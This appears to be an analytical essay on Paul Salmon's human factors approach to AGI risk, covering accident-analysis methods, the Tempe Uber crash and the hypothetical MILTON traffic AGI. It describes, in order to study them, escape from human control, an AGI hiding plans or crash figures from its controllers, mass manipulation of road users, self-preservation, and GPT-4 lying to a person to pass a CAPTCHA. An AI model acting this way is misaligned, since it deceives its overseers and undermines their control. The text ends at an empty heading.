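# Paul Salmon's human factors and systems analysis of risks from artificial general intelligence

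## Paul Salmon's background and his methods for analysing accidents

Paul Salmon is a professor of human factors at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland, Australia. He studies how accidents happen in transport, defence and other settings where many people and machines depend on one another. Since about 2019 he has argued that his field's methods for studying accidents can also help find and control the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that researchers should apply them before anyone deploys an AGI system.

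Salmon works in human factors and ergonomics (HFE), whose practitioners study how people interact with technology, tasks and organisations, and design for safety and wellbeing. He and his colleagues use "AGI" to mean an AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level and can improve itself. In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, McLean, Salmon and colleagues (2023) contrast AGI with "narrow" AI, which does one task or a few. That distinction was already blurring then. They cite researchers who saw early signs of general intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4, and the leading models have become much more general since.

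Salmon's first degree was in sports science, and 1202 The Human Factors Podcast's *Pushing the boundaries of Human Factors* (2021) traces his interest in human factors to the design of football boots. His 2008 doctorate was on distributed situation awareness in command and control. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The distributed version treats it as a property of a whole system, in which people and machines each hold some of the information and safety depends on it reaching whoever or whatever needs it in time.

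Salmon has since worked in areas including road and rail safety, aviation, defence, healthcare and cybersecurity. He created the Sunshine Coast's Centre for Human Factors and Systems Science, according to HFES Europe's *Paul Salmon*, and edits a journal on human factors in manufacturing and services. He came to AI through automation. In *Paul Matthew Salmon*, his profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, he traces his interest to Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation", which showed that automating a job can leave the human operator with its hardest parts. He first addressed AGI explicitly in *Humanising non-human systems* (Salmon, Carden and Hancock, 2019), a conference paper on HFE's potential role in designing it.

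### Why "human error" does not explain an accident

*State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review that Salmon co-wrote, reports that safety-critical industries commonly attribute 50 to 90 percent of accidents to human failure. The US road safety agency attributes 94 percent of crashes to the driver. Salmon calls this kind of figure "both misleading and unhelpful" in myosh's *beware of human error as a viable safety concept*. He accepts that people make errors, but treats those errors as consequences of conditions elsewhere in the system. An investigator who writes "pilot error" tends to stop there, recommend retraining, and leave those conditions unchanged.

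Read and colleagues retell a case that illustrates this. During the Second World War, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated why so many B-17 bombers crashed on landing. He found that pilots were retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps, because the two switches were identical and sat side by side. Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear switch and a wedge on the flap switch, and the errors virtually disappeared.

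Systems thinkers want to do more than redesign a switch. They study the sociotechnical system, meaning the people, organisations, rules and technology that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone. Read and colleagues distinguish complicated systems from complex ones. A jumbo jet is complicated, in that engineers can take it apart, analyse the parts and put it back together. The system becomes complex once it includes people, because small causes can have large effects, everyone acts on local knowledge, and the system keeps adapting to its surroundings. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how such a system can fail without anyone doing anything unusual, as pressure to save money and effort gradually moves everyday practice towards the limit of what is safe.

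The bomber story supports this larger argument less well than the smaller one. It shows that blaming the pilots was wrong, but also that fixing one component worked very well without anyone modelling the air force. The case for studying whole systems has to rest on accidents that persist after such fixes. Read and colleagues make roughly that case. They say accident rates in road, rail and aviation have levelled off in richer countries, and they attribute the remaining accidents to systemic causes that older methods cannot address. That is plausible, though ordinary diminishing returns would also produce a plateau.

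### One crash, three methods

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo fitted with the company's self-driving system, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues analysed the crash using eight methods, to choose one for a possible road collision investigation branch in the UK.

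The car was doing 39 mph in a 45 mph zone. Its only occupant, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to monitor the automation and take over in an emergency. Police counted 204 downward glances over 11.8 miles and allege that Vasquez was streaming a television show on a phone, which Vasquez disputes. Vasquez looked up about half a second before impact. The automation had meanwhile classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then as a car, then as a bicycle, and determined that emergency braking was needed. The car did not brake because Uber's engineers had disabled Volvo's braking system to stop false alarms from making the ride erratic.

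Analysts use Rasmussen's AcciMap, which dates from 1997, to look beyond human error and identify who contributed to an accident at every level of the system, and how. It is a diagram with a row for each level, from equipment and surroundings at the bottom to government and beyond at the top. The analyst places each relevant decision, action or failure in its row and draws arrows to whatever it influenced.

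Stanton and colleagues began with an Actor Map, which sets out by level everyone who shares responsibility for safety, and identified 19 actors. Their AcciMap has 39 decisions, actions and events. At the top is the lack of any international or national standard for testing automated cars. Further down is the test drivers' task, which looks badly designed. Drivers worked alone on eight-hour shifts, watching the road while also judging the car's performance and making notes on a tablet. At street level, a paved strip in the middle of the road looked like a crossing, and the only signs warning pedestrians that it wasn't one were small and unlit. Stanton and colleagues also recount that the tests came to Arizona after California revoked the cars' registrations in a dispute over permits and Arizona's governor encouraged Uber to continue there. They derive 21 possible recommendations from the analysis,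 including permits for road tests, two drivers per car, and leaving built-in safety systems switched on.

STAMP, which the engineer Nancy Leveson published in 2004, is based on control. In safety science, a control is anything that keeps a system within safe limits, from a brake to a law. Each level of a system imposes controls on the level below and needs feedback about whether they work. An accident happens when a control is missing or inadequate, when someone or something carries it out badly, or when feedback fails. A STAMP analyst therefore asks which controls should have prevented the accident and why they didn't.

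Stanton and colleagues conclude that the Tempe crash involved failures at every level, mainly of control rather than feedback. Volvo had allowed Uber's engineers to disable its braking system. Neither the state nor the federal government had rules on risk assessment and safe testing for automated vehicles. Uber's training did not protect against drivers using phones or engineers removing a safeguard.

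Salmon had a hand in developing the third method, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), with Stanton and others. Its question is who needed which information, for which task, and whether they got it. EAST describes a system as three linked networks, and Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, a separate report for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research body, lists what went into each one for the Tempe crash:

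- The task network connects the jobs that someone or something has to do, such as monitoring the road, monitoring the Uber display and providing warnings.
- The social network connects the agents, human or otherwise. The driver and the pedestrian are in it, and so are the lidar sensor and the emergency braking system.
- The information network connects what those agents need to know, such as the car's speed, its location and the classification of an obstacle.

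The analysts then marked 9 of the 16 tasks, 5 of the 19 agents and 8 of the 26 pieces of information as having performed below standard.

The counts mean little on their own, but the networks show something that a study of the driver alone would miss. The automation had detected an obstacle, but the driver had not, and the car gave no warning. The information therefore never reached the only agent who could still have acted on it. This is a failure of distributed situation awareness, and it suggests a different remedy from telling drivers to concentrate.

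EAST also has a weakness here. All 19 agents in the Tempe social network, apart from a streaming service, belong to the car or the street, and none is a manager, regulator or government. Stanton and colleagues say that EAST in general covers five of six system levels, so this analysis seems to be narrow because of where the analysts drew the boundary.

### How far to trust the comparison

AcciMap performed best of the eight methods. It covered every level of the system and six of the seven principles of accident causation that the authors took from Rasmussen, missing only the slow drift from safe to unsafe practice. A good result was to be expected, since AcciMap and the principles come from the same work by Rasmussen, as the authors partly acknowledge. They also scored the practical criteria, such as ease of use, themselves. In their favour, they ranked AcciMap above the method that Stanton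 and Salmon had helped to create.

The more serious gap is in reliability, meaning whether two analysts would draw the same map, and validity, meaning whether the map would show the real causes. Stanton and colleagues call these arguably the most important criteria and say that for most of the methods there is little or no evidence on either. For example, analysts choose the actors for an AcciMap at their own discretion.

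One of the eight methods was fault tree analysis, a technique from the early 1960s that works back from an accident through its immediate causes. It identified the disabled brakes, the long solo shifts, the missing warning and the misleading strip of paving. The systems methods, AcciMap and STAMP, added the upper levels of standards, regulators and governments. These levels matter most to anyone proposing new rules, but they are also the hardest to check, because an arrow from a missing standard to a death represents the analyst's judgement that a standard would have changed something.

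The diagrams also depend on the accuracy of the facts that go into them. Stanton and colleagues had a preliminary crash report and press coverage, and Stanton warned that details might change. At least one detail looks wrong. Their analyses treat the road as unlit and they recommend better lighting, but the US National Transportation Safety Board's official summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes street lights illuminating the road.

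The board's findings on organisational causes fit the systems analysis much better. The commentator Marc Green lists the contributing factors on his website, Visual Expert. They include Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of safeguards against operator complacency, all consequences of a poor safety culture. In STAMP's terms, oversight of operators is largely a matter of feedback, so the finding that control was the main problem might not have held up against the fuller evidence. Green notes in *Death By Uber 1* that Vasquez, the person nearest the crash, still faced charges while Uber escaped all liability.

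### Many-model thinking

Each method revealed something at Tempe that another did not emphasise. In 2019, Salmon and Gemma Read, a Sunshine Coast colleague, made a general case for using several methods together. They drew on many-model thinking from complexity science, which holds that every model of a complex system leaves something out, so an analyst should use more than one. To test whether different methods might contradict each other, they extracted the main insights from five HFE analyses of road trauma and compared them. The insights were compatible, and the strengths of one method made up for gaps in another.

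This is a fairly weak test, because five models can agree and still share a blind spot, especially when the people building them start from similar assumptions. Using several models is also expensive. About 1,700 people die on British roads each year, and Stanton and colleagues accept that there would not be enough money for an AcciMap of every death, let alone several kinds of analysis. They advised the proposed UK investigators to adopt one method and its companion map. Many-model thinking makes more sense for a small number of systems where the stakes are very high, which is how Salmon and his colleagues see AGI.

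### AGI has no accident record

The Tempe analysts worked from a police report, a streaming service's records and a preliminary investigation, and they still seem to have got the lighting wrong. Analysts of AGI have no crash to reconstruct. McLean and colleagues say that AGI's risks are hard to identify formally because the technology does not yet exist, and that the literature is unclear about what an AGI would do and where people would use it. They found few studies that specifically assess its risks, and little formal modelling.

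Salmon and his colleagues want to apply their accident analysis methods before the first accident happens. They point out that road transport has a history of responding slowly to the risks of new technology, including mobile phones and autonomous vehicles. They propose writing a detailed description of an imagined system, an "envisioned world", and using the methods to predict its risks. In an extension of EAST called Broken Links, for instance, analysts remove each transfer of information in turn and identify the risks that would result.

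Some of what happened at Tempe could plausibly happen with AGI too, including a person being left to supervise automation for hours, engineers switching off a safeguard because it was a nuisance, and governments competing to host the tests. McLean and colleagues also discuss risks that have no counterpart among the 39 entries on the Tempe map, such as an AGI developing unsafe goals of its own or removing itself from human control. To add those to the diagram, an analyst would have to draw on theory or expert opinion.

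## The literature review and expert opinion behind his call to human factors researchers

Before Salmon and his colleagues modelled an AGI system of their own, they used a fictional one to work out how HFE could help manage AGI's risks. In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) used Prometheus, an AGI from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). In Tegmark's story, a secretive team builds an AI that excels at programming other AI systems and lets it improve itself. The team uses it to make money, then to build a media empire, and eventually to take over the world.

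Salmon and colleagues identify fifteen categories of HFE method and consider what each could do in the design of such a system. They conclude that all fifteen could contribute, although certain methods would need extending. Salmon's examples of HFE's broad scope, in *Managing the risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Salmon et al., 2023), include the layout of a control room, operators' workload and decision-making, and the laws and organisations around the machine.

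*To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, published in The Conversation while the Tempe crash was still under investigation, explains how the methods for whole systems might work. Analysts would model a system's existing controls, model how an AGI would probably behave within them, and look for safety risks. They would then design new controls to fill the gaps and run the model again to check whether the risks were gone. Modelling the AGI's behaviour is the difficult step. HFE has decades of evidence about how people behave, but the article warns that many controls on people rely on consciousness, emotions and moral values, which an AGI could lack.

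The finding that all fifteen categories could help is of limited use because it doesn't help anyone choose between them. The three authors were also judging their own discipline, and considering what its methods might do is easier than showing that they work. Salmon seems to have recognized these limits. In 2023 he was still calling for clarity about which methods to apply and at what stage of an AGI's life, and he and his coauthors wrote that little published work demonstrated how HFE could influence AGI design.

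In *The ghost of Christmas yet to come*, published in The Conversation, Thompson, Salmon and colleagues (2020) give a lighter example of this kind of risk. They replace Santa with "SantaNet", an AGI whose goal is to deliver gifts to all the world's deserving children in one night. To find out who deserves a gift, SantaNet might put every child under surveillance. To reduce the number of deliveries, it might raise the standard for good behaviour, or even give children incentives to misbehave. It might also use up the Earth's resources making toys, a version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AGI turns the planet into a paperclip factory.

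The naughty list is the most instructive of these because SantaNet would be meeting its goal exactly as its designers wrote it, without malfunctioning. But the article lists possible outcomes identified by people who were looking for problems, and it gives no reason to think one outcome is more likely than another.

### Sixteen papers, six kinds of risk

*The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) is a systematic review, a literature search that follows explicit rules so that other researchers can repeat it. Salmon was one of its six authors. On 26 August 2020, the team searched three academic databases for papers that combined a term such as "artificial general intelligence" or "technological singularity" with a term such as "risk", "threat" or "safety". They included papers published in English in peer-reviewed journals that dealt with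 the risks of AI at or above human level. They excluded books, conference papers, preprints, editorials and earlier reviews, as well as papers that only discussed how to build an AGI or when it would arrive.

The search returned 136 records, or 97 without duplicates. The reviewers rejected 80 of those based on title and abstract and six more after reading them in full. They then added five from the reference lists of the papers they had kept, which brought the total to 16.

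Eight of the sixteen papers are philosophical discussions, five use modelling, two assess existing risk standards and legal arrangements, and one surveys people's expectations of how AGI will affect various jobs and technologies. The five modelling papers have little in common. Barrett and Baum (2017) come closest to accident analysis, using fault trees to trace how an AI might escape containment and cause a catastrophe. Naudé and Dimitri (2020) treat the race to build AGI as a contest in which every competitor spends resources but only one wins, and suggest that a second prize might make it safer. Miller (2019) uses probability theory to ask how evidence of dangerous AGI should affect humanity's optimism about its long-term survival.

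From these papers McLean and colleagues drew six categories of risk:

- An AGI removes itself from the control of its owners or managers, either during development or later.
- An AGI has unsafe goals, because people gave it bad ones or because it altered them while improving itself.
- Developers build an unsafe AGI, especially in a race to be first.
- An AGI has poor ethics, morals and values, or cannot reason morally at all.
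- Institutions manage AGI inadequately, because current risk management and law are not up to the job.
- AGI threatens humanity as a whole, through extinction or suffering on a vast scale.

These categories overlap a good deal and mix causes with outcomes. On an AcciMap, the race between developers would go near the top, the unsafe goal near the bottom, and the existential catastrophe would be the accident itself. A single disaster could easily belong to all six categories. An analyst could use the list as a set of prompts, but could not add up the categories or rank them.

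The review also cannot show how likely any of these risks is. It records concerns raised in sixteen journal articles by August 2020, and half of those articles rely on arguments from existing theories and concepts. McLean and colleagues note that experts who argue this way disagree with one another. Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, for instance, differ over whether containment would fail and whether people could make an AGI's goals safe. The reviewers assumed that someone will create AGI, so their results are not evidence of whether anyone will.

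The reviewers' claims about gaps in the literature are better supported. Only three of the sixteen papers described what the AGI would do. Formal risk assessment needs at least a description of the tasks and goals, and more recent methods also need a description of the surrounding system. The reviewers argue that nobody can accurately forecast the risks without these descriptions. They also found no research on defence, although a 2017 survey by Seth Baum had counted 45 active AGI projects, nine of them with military connections. Members of the group later supplied the missing detail for road transport in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* and for a combat drone in a study by Salmon, Baber and colleagues.

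Some of the scarcity comes from the reviewers' selection rules. McLean and colleagues excluded conference papers, though they acknowledge that computer scientists publish much of their new work at conferences. They also excluded preprints, such as Critch and Krueger's 2020 report on AI and human existential safety, and books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which the review's introduction cites repeatedly to explain why AGI is dangerous. The search therefore supports the claim that few journal articles had modelled AGI's risks, but not the broader claim that few people had.

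The reviewers cared about journals because governments and international bodies base many decisions on peer-reviewed research, and may underestimate the danger if the literature is made up of books and commentaries. Fewer than a third of the 314 sources in Sotala and Yampolskiy's well-known 2015 review of catastrophic AGI risk were peer-reviewed journal articles.

The six categories have since reached a wider audience through the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects published frameworks for classifying AI risks. The repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) presents the review as the eighth framework in the collection and says that philosophical discussion was apparently "by far" the most common method. Being listed there makes the categories easier to find and compare with others, but the evidence for them is still the same sixteen papers.

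### Ten researchers answer three questions

Human factors researchers had written little about AGI. For the 2023 paper, ten of them, including Salmon, answered three questions: what the main risks of AGI are, which human factors and ergonomics (HFE) concepts are critical in developing and operating it, and how HFE can help make it safe, ethical and usable. Each wrote independently, with a guideline of about 500 words in total. Salmon collated the answers and wrote the introduction and summary, and the group allowed only minor corrections to each person's answers.

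Salmon's biggest concern is that people will try to create something that helps humanity flourish and instead make us obsolete or miserable. He finds it most worrying that catastrophe could come from an AGI that "simply seeks to do what it was designed to do". If he is right, analysts would have to study how the AGI interacts with everything around it, as well as check each component for faults.

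His second answer covers nearly the whole discipline, but he singles out a few things as critical. People and AGI have to work well together, and their awareness of a situation has to be compatible. The wider system needs new laws, standards, testing and certification, and the organisations that use AGI need training, supervision and emergency procedures. Here he assumes that an AGI should be a tool to assist humans, but in his first answer he describes it as a new species, far more intelligent than us. Training and emergency procedures are sensible precautions with a powerful tool, but it is much less clear how they would help with a more intelligent species.

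The ten experts were the paper's coauthors rather than a sample of the profession. Seven had already worked on the Prometheus paper or the systematic review, and the other three were Catherine Burns, Nancy Cooke and Missy Cummings. *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* reports "broad agreement" in its abstract that AGI potentially poses an existential threat. The paper's summary of the answers lists existential threats beside six names, all of them among the seven earlier collaborators. Ten people are too few to draw much from the split between the two groups, but the agreement is largely among researchers who had already written about the subject together.

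### The dissenters

Cooke, who studies teamwork between people and machines at Arizona State University, does not think AGI is possible, because humans and AI are intelligent in different ways. Cooke does not expect AI to replicate people, just as one would not expect people to replicate a dog's sense of smell. Even if someone built an AGI, Cooke argues, its risks would resemble those of guns, planes and social media, which people can use for good or ill. Cooke thinks it is better to build narrow AI for work that is dull, dirty or dangerous. A dog can learn to sniff out drugs or bombs but not both, and specialised AI could be reliable in the same way.

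Part of this disagreement is about definitions. An AGI in Salmon's sense could match people across many tasks without replicating them, and on that definition Cooke's denial looks much weaker than it did in 2023. Progress in AI does not settle the separate question of whether anyone should want AGI. Cooke suggests instead using AI to coordinate large networks of people and narrow systems, but this has its own difficulty. Neville Stanton, another of the ten, argues that the danger depends on how far an AI is embedded in connected systems as well as on how intelligent it is, and a coordinator would be connected to everything it coordinates.

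Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, is much more worried about people who think AGI has already arrived. Some Tesla drivers climbed into the back seat because their cars seemed able to drive themselves, even though the manufacturer had told them to be ready to take over. Cummings expected people to overtrust ChatGPT in the same way, and thought someone would eventually die after following its medical advice. This is a standard human factors concern and requires no assumptions about superintelligence. It also applies to the Tempe case, where a person was supposed to supervise a car that could mostly drive itself.

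Cummings's warning has held up better than the reasons given for it. The paper went online on 28 May 2023, and Cummings described ChatGPT as "unquestionably" a narrow application and basically a statistical pattern-matching tool. "Narrow" is no longer a reasonable description of leading models, which now write software, carry out long tasks on their own and do original mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, solved an open problem of Paul Erdős's about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, and Jared Lichtman, an expert on such sets, judged the proof among the most elegant possible. People can still overtrust these more capable systems, because they have less reason to check a system that is usually right.

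Two judgments about timing are also out of date. McLean had come to think AGI was possible but "still a long way off". Stanton cited predictions from a 2011 paper that ranged from 50 to 100 years to never, and those dates now look much too distant. His case for HFE depended partly on that delay, because he thought the discipline could help most during design and development, before anyone used an AGI.

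Chris Baber of the University of Birmingham objects to the most common proposal for making AGI safe, aligning its values with ours. He says the usual approach treats values as utilities, or numerical scores for outcomes, and counts two parties as aligned when their actions serve the same score. If designers write the scores themselves, they may end up in an arms race with the AGI, each countering the other's latest formula. He thinks having an AI infer the scores by watching what people do fails too, because it still assumes that human values are clear and consistent enough to turn into numbers. He would prefer an AGI that learns to appreciate the consequences of actions case by case, through narrative and negotiation.

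This is a good objection to writing down a formula for human values, but Baber does not explain how to train the alternative. Developers already have people compare a model's answers to particular requests, which is a step towards judging cases in context. But they then commonly turn those comparisons into a numerical reward, to which Baber's objection also applies. His coauthors do not reply to him, and several take a different view. Tony Carden calls work on value alignment essential but insufficient. McLean wants an AGI to balance competing goals, such as safety and efficiency, using priority limits or trade-off algorithms, which would require some of the quantifying that Baber distrusts.

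Gemma Read also dissents, arguing that many traditional HFE concepts could become redundant once superintelligent systems are widespread. People probably could not monitor or control such systems through ordinary interfaces, and the AGI itself would probably design any interfaces that remained. Workload, usability and an individual's situation awareness would matter less. Read expects ideas about whole systems to last longer, such as designing social institutions and technology together so that regulation keeps pace.

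That is hard to reconcile with the Prometheus paper's finding that every category of method can contribute. In his summary, Salmon nevertheless treats the ten answers as further support for the view that all HFE concepts are relevant. The two positions may apply to different periods. Carden expects a gradual path from narrow AI to AGI, and proposes that analysts reassess the risks each time a system gains a new ability. Control rooms and workload would matter for the earlier systems on that path, even if Read is right about the later ones.

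### The call to join development teams

Peter Hancock of the University of Central Florida had co-written the paper on why HFE can and should contribute to AGI, but in 2023 he did not expect the discipline to make much difference. Companies adopt human-centred design when it helps profits, he argues, and drop it when they think it threatens them. HFE also works partly through professional standards, which take far too long to write. He predicts that the discipline will be a "laudable, logical, but little‐felt influence", and that an AGI will most likely defeat any limits people try to impose on it.

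In a brief reply, Salmon grants, citing Hancock, that in one sense the horse has already bolted, but says he is optimistic because awareness of HFE's role in AI is growing. He offers little evidence for this, and the paper's abstract counts against it, since Salmon et al. report little sign that HFE was influencing AGI development programs. Salmon also suspects that people in AI safety do not fully understand what his discipline does or could do.

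Salmon wants HFE practitioners to join the multidisciplinary teams developing AGI and stay involved from design through to operation, which he says they will not achieve by talking to each other. Burns, who works on human factors at the University of Waterloo, argues more sharply that developers will not ask for help, so HFE researchers should publish in computer science and engineering journals, and their students should take courses in AI and machine learning. Cummings wants researchers with equal training in both fields. These appeals appeared in a human factors journal, as the Prometheus paper had. The systematic review did more to reach readers outside the field, since it was published in an artificial intelligence journal.

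Others in the discipline have made similar appeals. Grote (2023), in *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence*, urged HFE researchers to translate ethical principles into design principles and to pay more attention to large-scale systems. An undated preprint, *The Moral Compass as a Design Constraint*, adapts Rasmussen's framework to treat AGI alignment as a problem of control between levels of a system. Salmon wrote in *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths* (February 2025) that there had still been little work on how AI interacts with the wider sociotechnical system. These sources are evidence of how HFE researchers see their own position, but they don't establish whether AI developers now work with them. Developers who want to know what HFE could add would probably learn more from a worked example than from another appeal.

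## Modelling a road network and a combat drone run by AGI

Eight researchers, including Salmon, McLean and Read, have published two worked examples, one on an AGI that manages the roads of an Australian state and the other on an AGI-based combat drone. Neither system exists, so the team had to invent each one before looking for its risks.

Salmon and his colleagues described the purposes, equipment and people of the system in each envisioned world in enough detail to analyse it much as they would an existing one. Planners in business and spaceflight do something similar. This approach makes general worries about AGI specific. For example, a designer can more easily address a control room that doesn't receive the AGI's plans than the general possibility that an AGI escapes human control. However, each finding holds only for the system the analysts imagined.

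### MILTON and its roads

*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* describes MILTON, the Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network, which a state government would own and introduce around 2050. MILTON would control autonomous vehicles, road infrastructure, changeable signs and surveillance systems. The team assumed that partly automated and ordinary cars would still be on the roads by then. MILTON's goals would be to make the roads safe, efficient, and environmentally and economically sustainable. Technicians, programmers and computer scientists would monitor it.

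The researchers designed MILTON in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which jobs an AGI could take over in running the roads. In the other two, they mapped the new system using Work Domain Analysis, part of a framework that the engineer Kim Vicente set out in 1999. They drew on a STAMP model of Australia's current roads and also considered privacy, fairness and whether the public would trust MILTON.

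Work Domain Analysis describes a system's purposes and the resources it has to achieve them, rather than the steps people follow. The analyst draws a hierarchy, usually with five levels: the system's purposes, the values and measures that show whether it is achieving them, its functions, the processes its equipment makes possible, and the physical objects. The levels above an element show why it is there, and the levels below show how it works. On a road, for example, a camera detects vehicles so that someone can monitor traffic, which helps to reduce crashes and so serves the purpose of safe travel.

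Six of the eight researchers then met for two days and used the hierarchy to build EAST's task, social and information networks. The task network has five main tasks: operating the roads, monitoring the roads, operating the AGI, managing the AGI, and managing public relations. These contain 37 sub-tasks, and humans monitor only the management of the AGI. The social network has 33 agents, including police, cyclists, insurers, cameras and phone apps. The information network has 41 items, ranging from traffic status to MILTON's "imagination", meaning its simulations of different courses of action.

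### From a missing message to a risk

To apply Broken Links, the analysts list the information that should pass along each link between two tasks or two agents. For each item, they write down what could go wrong if it didn't arrive, then sort the results into categories.

For example, MILTON should send crash and injury data to the state government, where officials would use the data to spot trends, such as a new kind of crash between connected autonomous vehicles. The analysts record a safety risk if the data don't arrive, because officials would miss these trends and leave road safety policy unchanged.

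Repeating this across the networks produced 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents.

| Category of risk | Between tasks | Between agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 65 | 118 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 |
| Escape from human control | 11 | 10 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 |
| Design | none reported | 26 |
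| Self-preservation | 1 | 2 |

The columns add up to more than 141 and 222 because the categories overlap. For example, if MILTON doesn't have the status of the connected vehicles, it can't manage them safely or efficiently, so that risk counts under both headings.

These counts don't measure probability or severity. The analysts used Broken Links to look for failures of information, so they were bound to find some. The totals also depend on how finely they divided the information. They listed incidents, hazards and crash data separately, and merging these would have lowered the safety count without making the roads safer.

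The same problem affects what the team calls a core finding, that missing information could harm MILTON's ability to learn and improve. The researchers coded 362 of the 363 risks as obstacles to improving MILTON, the road system or both, which gives designers very little help in deciding where to start. They concede that it may seem obvious that missing data would make MILTON perform worse.

The team says earlier research on AGI risk had not identified the 73 public relations risks. If MILTON doesn't tell people how it is performing against its goals, they may stop trusting it, and the government might have to remove it. The team treats this as a failure, but the public's power to get rid of a system it distrusts is also a safeguard, and an AGI that was very good at public relations could weaken it.

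### Hidden plans and persuasion

The examples of escape from human control mostly concern what MILTON's controllers can see. If MILTON doesn't share its plans, behaviour, awareness or reasons for its decisions, they can't check whether these match what it is supposed to be doing. The team therefore wants controllers to know what the AGI is aware of and to have access to its "mind", including its data, simulations and plans. This would extend distributed situation awareness to cover the AGI's understanding of events.

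That is a sensible requirement, but Broken Links tests only part of it. The method covers the effects of messages that don't arrive, but not of false messages that do. An AGI that sent its controllers a reassuring but false plan would leave every link intact. The researchers do consider deception, suggesting that MILTON might hide rising crash figures to avoid losing some of its autonomy. They also cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4 got a person's help with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. However, they base their expectation of such behaviour on AI research and theory, not on the network.

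In a more speculative entry, the team says that if MILTON doesn't receive its objectives from the people managing it, it "may choose to perform its own functions" and escape control. A system with no objectives might just as easily do nothing. The researchers cite Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, but it assumes an agent that already has objectives. The thesis holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent will develop sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and preventing its own deactivation, because they help it achieve its main objectives.

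The team also worries about how MILTON might influence road users. In the team's model, MILTON probably has no direct connection to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so it would have to reach them through apps, social media, news media and radio. It could use these channels for misinformation and mass manipulation. For example, a reasonable goal such as reducing crashes could lead it to campaign to get fallible human drivers off the roads. It could also lobby governments, influence insurers to raise premiums, or make the roads less usable for those drivers.

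To support this argument, the researchers use two measures of an agent's position in the network. Closeness reflects how few steps it takes to reach the other agents, and betweenness reflects how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. Personal apps score highest on both. In their discussion, the researchers also place social media and news media among the top three for closeness, but their figures put the police second, at 0.82, with social media and news media both at 0.78. The police also rank above social media for betweenness. On these figures, an AGI seeking to influence road users might do better to work through the police, a possibility the researchers don't discuss.

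### The missing links

The social network has a more serious inconsistency. The researchers say that it includes only interactions between MILTON and other agents, and they list the omission of all other interactions as a limitation. Such a network of 33 agents could have at most 64 links, counting both directions, but *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* reports 546.

The figure of 546 links doesn't look like a misprint. If every agent linked to every other, there would be 1,056 links, and 546 is about half of that, which is consistent with the density of 0.51 that the team reports. The scores for individual agents also require far more than 64 links. Pedestrians, for example, have outgoing links to about 20 other agents, but the description allows them at most one.

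The team most likely calculated its measures on a full network and then broke only MILTON's links. This fits the published examples, where every risk from a link between agents has MILTON at one end. If so, the 222 risks are unaffected and only the description of the network needs correcting. But the argument about persuasion depends on the full network. With only MILTON's links, no other agent could act as a bridge, so MILTON could not reach pedestrians it has no direct link to. The apps can pass on its influence to them only through links that the researchers say they left out.

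### Validation, speed and the year 2050

McLean did the main analysis of the broken links, Salmon reviewed it, and the other authors suggested revisions. Nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks. The authors defend this by saying that some of them developed the methods and that the team has extensive experience in road safety. They also say that no outside experts are available, because as far as they know nobody is developing an AGI to manage roads. That last argument is weak, since traffic engineers, police officers and AI researchers could each have checked the part of the model they knew about. A second team could also have designed its own MILTON from the same brief, to see how many of the 363 risks it found too.

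The analysis also leaves out the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet, including cyberattacks. Salmon and his co-authors acknowledge this and recommend separate research, but the gap is large because MILTON would communicate with the public through apps and social media.

McLean criticised this family of methods in 2023, when ten human factors researchers gave their views on AGI. McLean wrote that most current HFE methods produce static pictures and are often slow to apply, while an AGI would probably learn and improve itself quickly. McLean also doubted that methods that assume a hierarchy, such as STAMP, would suit future systems organised more like networks, and wanted to combine HFE methods with computer simulations that analysts can run many times. The MILTON study, for example, models the system's initial roll-out, but many of the team's fears are about what MILTON might become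 after it has learned and improved itself.

The choice of 2050 has also aged. The team based it on estimates, published in 2011 and 2016, that AGI would arrive between 2040 and 2070. The project's University of the Sunshine Coast web page, *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, went further and described arrival by 2050 as "the consensus". Some forecasts are now much earlier. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within "the next decade or less". This is one writer's expectation, and neither it nor the 2050 date is a consensus.

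If AGI arrived earlier, there would probably be fewer autonomous vehicles on the roads than the team imagined, and more people driving. Private companies build today's most general AI systems and sell them for many purposes, so a state might adapt one of those rather than own an AGI made for its roads. The company that built it would then be one of the most important agents in the system. MILTON's social network includes controllers and maintainers for the AGI, but no AI developer, and its only regulator is the federal road regulator.

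### The combat drone

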